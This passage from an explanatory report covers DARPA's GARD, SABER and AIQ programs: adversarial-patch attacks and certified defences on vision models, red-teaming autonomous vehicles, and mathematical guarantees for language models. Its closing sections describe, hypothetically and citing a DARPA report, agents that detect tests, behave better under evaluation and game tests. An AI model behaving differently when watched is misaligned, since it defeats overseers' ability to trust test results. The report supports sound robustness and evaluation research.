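They also showed that a weak test can make a defence look much better than it is. One published defence against patches smooths out regions where pixel values change sharply. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a patch covering 2 percent of the picture. The network labelled 78 percent of the images correctly when the attacker ignored the defence, but only 14 percent when the attacker took the smoothing into account. With another defence, which looks for suspicious regions and masks them, accuracy fell from 56 to 13 percent. The lower figures are the ones that matter to an army, because an enemy who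 captures or buys a copy of a system can study its defences.

### What a certificate covers

A certified defence replaces the search for bad changes with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. One of the most widely used methods is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in February 2019, ten months before GARD's planned start. It works as follows:

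1. A program makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel value, with standard deviation *σ*.
2. The network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. If that label wins a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the answer.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The method works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote cannot change much. In practice the program estimates *p* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

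Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5 and the top label wins 90 percent of the votes. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The size of a change to the picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values. A 50-by-50 sticker on a greyscale picture shifts 2,500 pixel values by about 0.5 each, so its size is about √(2,500 × 0.25) = 25, nearly forty times the radius. The radius allows a shift of 0.5 in one pixel value but not in two. The certificate is correct for changes within the radius, but it gives no protection against a sticker on a stop sign.

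### Certified defences against patches

Protection against stickers needs a certificate designed for them. Chiang and colleagues, whose work GARD helped to fund, proposed what they describe as the first such certificate. For a patch in a given position, they let every pixel inside it take any value from 0 to 1 and hold the other pixels fixed. They calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest for every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer. The calculation has to cover every position, and a 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image.

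On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their best network gave correct answers certified against a 5-by-5 patch for 30.3 percent of the test pictures. Without a patch, it labelled only 47.8 percent correctly, compared with about 66 percent for undefended networks in the same study, whose accuracy fell to 0.4 percent under attack. The certified figure is a lower limit because the calculation overestimates what a patch can do. When the researchers replaced the square with lines, diamonds and other shapes of about the same area, at least 25 percent of the pictures kept their certificates. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

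*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), from MIT work that DARPA also supported, applied a different design to ImageNet. The network classifies the picture from one vertical strip at a time, with everything else masked, and the class with the most votes across all the strips wins. A patch can affect only the votes from strips it touches. With strips 19 pixels wide, a 32-by-32-pixel patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. In the worst case it shifts 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, so it cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than 100. An image 224 pixels wide provides 224 votes, so a result of 163 to 61 would be enough.

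This design certified 38.3 percent of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2 percent of the picture. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 69.3 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for the same kind of network without the defence. Wider strips raised that accuracy to 73.2 percent with almost no loss of certified images. The design was a large improvement on earlier methods, but most images still had no certificate, and the proof assumes a single patch of limited size.

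These two defences only label whole pictures. A vehicle also has to locate objects, which is harder to protect. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to find patches, so that a program could black them out before the picture reaches the object detector. If the patch-finding network makes few enough mistakes, a further step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch by blacking out every square of a permitted size that roughly matches what the network found. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about a learned component, as the supply truck's braking calculation did. It applies only to removing the patch, not to whether the detector then works correctly.

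In tests with 100-by-100-pixel patches, the defence raised the detector's score from 14.4 to 45.0 percent, compared with 49.0 percent when there was no attack. By GARD's main measure, it recovered 0.88 of the loss, which is above the program's second-phase target for images but below its final one. The comparison with these targets is approximate because GARD's evaluators set their own scenarios.

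### The public tools

In December 2021, nine months into Tompkins's time as director, DARPA (2021) announced the public release of GARD's evaluation tools. Draper compared the approach with cryptography, which has improved by being open to attack.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences for people who build AI systems. It began outside GARD, but GARD paid to extend it. Armory, the testbed, is for people who evaluate systems that someone else may have built. It uses ART's attacks to run the same scenario repeatedly, so that different teams can compare their results. APRICOT is a set of photographs of real scenes containing printed adversarial patches. Google's self-study material consists of "test dummies", defences with known faults that researchers can use to practise diagnosing failures.

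Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* shows what the testbed produces. DAPRICOT is a relative of APRICOT in which software inserts the patch into photographed scenes. An attack succeeds when the detector reports the object that the attacker chose. Each row below covers 100 test examples:

| Attack | Patch size | Success with no defence | Success with baseline defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | All | 99% | 99% |
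| Masked PGD | Small | 97% | 97% |
| Robust DPatch | All | 56% | 61% |
| Robust DPatch | Small | 51% | 60% |

Masked PGD is the step-by-step search described above, confined to the area of the patch. It succeeded almost every time, and the baseline defence made no difference. Robust DPatch looks for a patch that still works when the picture shifts or the light changes. This is harder, and it succeeded less often. Its success rate rose slightly when the defence was on, but with 100 examples a difference of five points could easily be chance.

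These figures are for a baseline defence, not GARD's best work. The announcement required the testbed's builders to supply baseline defences for other teams to beat. The table shows that the test was hard and that an off-the-shelf defence did not help.

Printed patches can be much weaker. On the APRICOT photographs, Liu and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended detector achieved the attacker's aim only 7.97 percent of the time, and their defence cut that to 2.17 percent. The detectors and tests differ, so the 8 percent is not directly comparable with the 99 percent. The gap is probably due in part to the APRICOT patches being printed, which meant they could not be adjusted to each photograph.

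### Handover and the "state-of-the-art" claim

Matt Turek, Fisher's deputy, discussed GARD at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 27 March 2024. In the transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he says the program had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He also says some of its tools and capabilities had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which could adapt them for military use. He does not say which ones, or whether any fielded system used them.

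The program was already closing. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, and nothing for 2025. Draper had expected IBM to continue ART and Two Six to continue Armory after DARPA's funding ended. DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, still directs researchers to the tools.

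Turek's claim is plausible if "state-of-the-art" means as good as anything else available. The certified defences of Chiang and colleagues and the patch removal of Liu and colleagues were real advances on earlier work. But the best available defence can still be far too weak for a vehicle that carries soldiers. Draper said that practice was ahead of theory. Encryption experts can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but Draper knew of no equivalent for defending AI. Researchers were still working on the patch problem long after GARD ended. *CertMask* (2025) proposes another certified defence that masks parts of the image, and *MRCert* (October 2026) tries to certify answers for images that already contain a patch when they reach a deployed system.

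DARPA's later assessment limits the claim further. Budget documents that DefenseScoop quoted in 2024 described GARD as producing systems "suitable for use in adversarial environments". A year later, in *SABER*, the agency justified a new program on the grounds that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The two statements are compatible only because GARD never tested military systems. Its defences may have been the best in the laboratory, but nobody had shown how well they would protect a drone in the field, or how well the attacks would work there.

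### SABER

DARPA launched the new program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025, two months after Tompkins left. Its manager is Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. SABER is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles in realistic conditions.

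Bastian also thinks earlier work focused too much on the model itself. He explained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, or the links that carry data between them. SABER's red team may therefore combine adversarial patches with hacking and radio jamming, as long as the aim is to make the AI fail. The program covers systems that classify and navigate. It excludes large language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

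Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his presentation to prospective bidders, set out two nine-month exercises. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, the red team tries to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team's effectiveness is

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

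where *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 15 km/h, *P* is 0.75. The goal is to raise *R* by 40 percent between the first experiment and the last. A red team could do that partly by making its attacks quicker or cheaper, without slowing the vehicle any further, so *R* alone will not show how much damage an enemy could do.

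In a slide from the same presentation, DARPA states that no adequate techniques and tools exist for military red teams to test AI in operation, and it cites the documentation of ART, one of GARD's tools, as an illustration. ART was thus prominent enough for DARPA to use as a reference point, but its attacks on models were not enough to test a whole vehicle. SABER measures attacks and does not aim to build defences, so it may find weaknesses that GARD's methods cannot repair.

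Contracts followed slowly. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Bastian's schedule allows four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise. If the schedule started with BAE's award, the exercise would end around March 2027.

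## AIQ: mathematical guarantees for generative AI

SABER leaves out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but AIQ, which DARPA had announced ten months earlier, covers them. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) explains that a chatbot may answer a question correctly, then give a completely different answer when someone rewords the question slightly or changes the order of its words. AIQ's program manager, Patrick Shafto, said that testers quiz AI systems as they would a person, with no reason to think the answers would stay the same after even a simple rewording. A commander therefore cannot tell from a good score how the system will perform in use.

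Later studies partly support this complaint. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four AI systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Rewording the questions changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary rewording did little harm, but that the order in which the model received the same evidence mattered.

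Shafto is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University who joined DARPA in September 2023, according to ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026). He hypothesizes that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. The theory should predict when a capability will or will not appear, and explain why.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the program's broad agency announcement, calls existing evaluation methods ad hoc and attributes real mistakes to them. In one example, researchers reported that some abilities emerge suddenly as models grow, but later work traced the jumps to how the answers were scored. Suppose a model must add two numbers and gets credit only if all five digits of the sum are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3 percent. At 80 percent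 per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump. A theory that predicts capabilities needs a measure that avoids this distortion.

### Three levels and two kinds of team

AIQ divides the problem into three levels, which Intelligence Community News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day* defines briefly. The first level, specific problems, concerns individual inputs and outputs. For example, a model may correctly work out how long a convoy takes to cover 60 km at 30 km/h. A theory at this level should predict whether the model will also solve a similar problem, such as 90 km at 45 km/h.

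The second level covers classes of problems, which are whole collections of inputs, such as all questions about travel time. It also covers combinations of skills. For example, a planner might want to know whether a model that is good at reading maps and doing arithmetic can read a distance off a map and then calculate the journey time.

At the third level, natural classes of problems, researchers start with a type of task and identify the model design or training data that suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would do better at logical reasoning. Some of the methods DARPA suggests for this level would predict a model's behaviour before it is trained.

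AIQ divides its teams into two technical areas. In the first, mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists derive results about when a model's performance carries over to new problems. In the second, specialists in AI evaluation test those results on full-size models. No organisation may work in both areas, so none tests its own results.

For specific problems, DARPA's target is for a theory's prediction to fall within 5 percent of the test result. The evaluators can withhold some questions, let the theorists work from the rest, and compare the prediction with the model's score on the withheld questions. For classes of problems, the theory has to predict the model's responses correctly, with some credit for brevity. At the third level, it has to predict which model will perform best.

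The program also has to work for models whose makers keep the details secret. DARPA's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), sets the goal of assessing capabilities "without access to internals", meaning without seeing the network's weights or internal calculations. Researchers may still study the internals of open models, because secret models have similar designs. For the evaluations, DARPA planned to "close" open models by training them further, presumably so that the theorists would face a model they had not already studied.

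### What a test score can guarantee

Part of what AIQ wants already exists in statistics. Suppose a model has a true success rate *s* on questions from some source, and a tester puts *n* independent questions from that source to it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score misses *s* by *ε* or more:

P(|score − *s*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

With 1,000 questions, the right-hand side equals 5 percent when *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A tester who measures a score of 90 percent can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate lies between 85.7 and 94.3 percent. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes about 18,400 questions.

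This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works. But as with the trials of the supply truck's camera, the questions must be independent, and future questions must come from the same source. Ten versions each of 100 questions, for example, do not count as 1,000 independent questions.

The margin also affects AIQ's own target, because 5 percent of a test score of 80 percent is 4 points, slightly less than the uncertainty in a score from 1,000 questions. A theory's prediction could meet the target and still be about 8 points from the true rate, so the evaluators need large tests to show that the prediction is accurate.

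### Rewordings and new tasks

To extend the guarantee to reworded questions, a tester needs to know how often rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If the model answers 90 percent of the original questions correctly, and rewording makes 10 percent of those answers wrong, it will still answer at least 81 percent of the reworded questions correctly. The figure may be higher, because rewording can also correct wrong answers. Changes in both directions can cancel out, as they seem to have done in the study of tissue images, where accuracy held steady while many answers changed.

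*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this kind of instability. One measure is the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong when it is replaced by the majority answer across several rewordings. Another is the share of questions for which the rewordings produce at least two different answers. Testers can also apply Hoeffding's inequality to these rates, but the result covers only rewordings like those they tried, which may differ from what a tired soldier would type in abbreviations.

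A guarantee that covers every rewording of a question must rest on a property of the model itself. One tool DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a model gives each possible answer a score, and no score can change by more than twice the distance between two questions. If a rewording lies at distance 0.1 from the original, each score moves by at most 0.2. A correct answer that scored at least 0.5 higher than any other will still lead by at least 0.1, so the model will still choose it. The hard part is finding a measure of distance that places questions with the same meaning close together, and then proving a limit small enough to be useful.

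*CluCERT* (2025) adapts randomized smoothing from images to text. The method replaces some words in each copy of a sentence with words of similar meaning, instead of adding noise to pixels. The vote across the copies can support a certificate against a limited number of word substitutions, but rewriting the whole sentence may go well beyond that limit.

Performance on new tasks is even harder to guarantee. If a fifth of the questions a model gets in use come from an untested source, the 1,000-question test guarantees only that it answers at least 0.8 × 85.7, or about 69 percent, of all questions correctly, because it could get every question from the new source wrong. To guarantee more than 69 percent, researchers need a theory that connects performance on the new questions with something they know about the model, such as what it learned in training.

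### What the teams have found

All the known results date from after Tompkins's time at DARPA. The agency asked for full proposals by August 2024 and told bidders to budget for a start on 15 January 2025, five days before she left. The known contracts came in May 2025, when SRI International won $1,768,725 on the 15th, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), and Kitware won $3,715,656 on the 19th. HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* lists Kitware's contract as lasting three years, which matches AIQ's two planned 18-month phases. Counting from that award, the first phase would end around November 2026.

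DARPA also gave $1.8 million to researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University for work that closely matches AIQ's aims, though the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* does not name the program. The team wants language models to give stable answers when the wording changes, partly through smoothing, and to handle unfamiliar tasks and deliberate attacks.

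The most developed theoretical result comes from an AIQ-funded group at Harvard. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied how a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. They chose a task simple enough to analyse completely. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow the rule

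*y* = ⟨*x*, *w*⟩ + noise

where *x* is a list of numbers, *w* is a hidden list of weights that defines the task, and ⟨*x*, *w*⟩ multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The model has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the next *y*. It has practised on many tasks during training, but the test tasks may follow a different pattern.

Letey and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average error of a simplified model. The first part of the formula depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their direction, and the second measures how poorly the test tasks line up with the training tasks. They explain the second part with a simpler measure, which multiplies the variation in the test tasks by the inverse of the variation in the training tasks. Suppose tasks can vary in two directions, and the training tasks varied four times as much in the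 first as in the second. Test tasks that vary only in the second direction then count as four times as misaligned as test tasks that vary by the same amount only in the first. The model should do worse on them because its training tasks varied less in that direction.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists and very large amounts of training data, but it agreed with simulations that used lists of 120 numbers. Surprisingly, it also implies that training on a greater variety of tasks reduces the error when training and test tasks match well, but can increase it when they match badly. Training on exactly the kind of task that the model will face later is not always best either.

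This is the kind of explanation Shafto asked for, since it relates success on new tasks to a measurable property of the training. Letey and colleagues also found that their measure predicts the performance of more realistic networks, though these were also trained on only this one kind of problem. Applying the theory to a chatbot would require a comparable description of everything it was trained on and everything its users will ask, which nobody has.

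Other researchers work from a model's answers alone. AIQ paid for *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), on sorting models into classes without seeing inside them. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), a related paper not known to have AIQ funding, predicts a model's score on a long test from its answers to a few of the questions:

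1. Testers put the same questions to many models, several times each.
2. A program turns every answer into a list of numbers and averages the repeats.
3. A second calculation places each model on a map, with models that answer alike close together.
4. The testers place a new model on the map and estimate its score from those of the earlier models.

The estimate depends on the model's position on the map, which testers must infer from a limited number of answers. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) bounds how far the inferred position is likely to be from the true one, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for a test score. Predicting scores from the map can save a lot of testing, but the predictions are for an existing test, so any gap between that test and real use remains. They are also likely to be poor for a new model that behaves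 unlike any of the earlier ones.

### MAGNET and the first year

Kitware leads testing of the theories. Its toolkit, MAGNET (Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit), runs large models on suitable datasets and compares the results with a theory's predictions. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) explains that MAGNET also generates difficult problems from outside the original subject area. "Evaluation cards" record what each developer claims for a system and under what constraints. They serve as a kind of contract between developer and tester, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient assumption once the results are in.

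On 10 July 2026, Shafto reviewed the program's first year at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop in Seoul. In the abstract of his talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He spoke of "promising avenues" towards guarantees, which suggests AIQ did not yet have them.

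The talk also covered using AI to translate AIQ's theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026). This can catch mistakes in the mathematics and give researchers reliable results to use in new proofs. It cannot show that a theorem's assumptions hold for a real language model, a limit that formal verification also had with vehicles. Checking those assumptions is MAGNET's role. Neither of Kitware's two accounts gives the number of theories that have met the 5 percent target.

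### When the model recognises the test

One fair objection is that no test distribution matches real use. Soldiers will ask questions that no tester thought of, in situations that did not exist when the test was written. The objection is stronger for models that can detect when they are being tested. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) follows its instructions 99 percent of the time when it detects a test and 90 percent of the time otherwise. A thousand test questions will give a score of about 99 percent, and a million will only make that figure more precise. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but only for the agent's behaviour under test.

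The best reply to this objection is that AIQ does not aim to rely on test scores alone. Its theories are supposed to predict results in untested situations, and MAGNET's unfamiliar problems can expose a theory that works only on standard questions. A theory based on a model's design and training, like that of Letey and colleagues, would not depend on the model behaving normally during a test. This answers the first half of the objection in principle, though so far only for very simple tasks. The reply is weaker for the second half, because AIQ ultimately aims to assess secret models from the outside. If those models answer differently under test, the evidence that goes into the theory is misleading.

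DARPA now treats this as an open research problem. Its 2026 report, *AI Forge*, sets out research challenges for a program that the agency runs with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. According to the report, results from today's fixed tests "do not credibly predict real-world performance", and capable agents can game the tests once they learn that they are being tested.

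The report calls for tests that change as quickly as the systems do, in which evaluators disrupt an agent's surroundings and probe it for deception. It also calls for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures, which don't show up in an average score. Simply repeating trials will not be enough, because by the same calculation as in the supply truck example, showing that an agent fails at most once in a million missions would take about three million trials without a failure. Every trial would also have to be realistic enough that the agent behaved as it would on a real mission.
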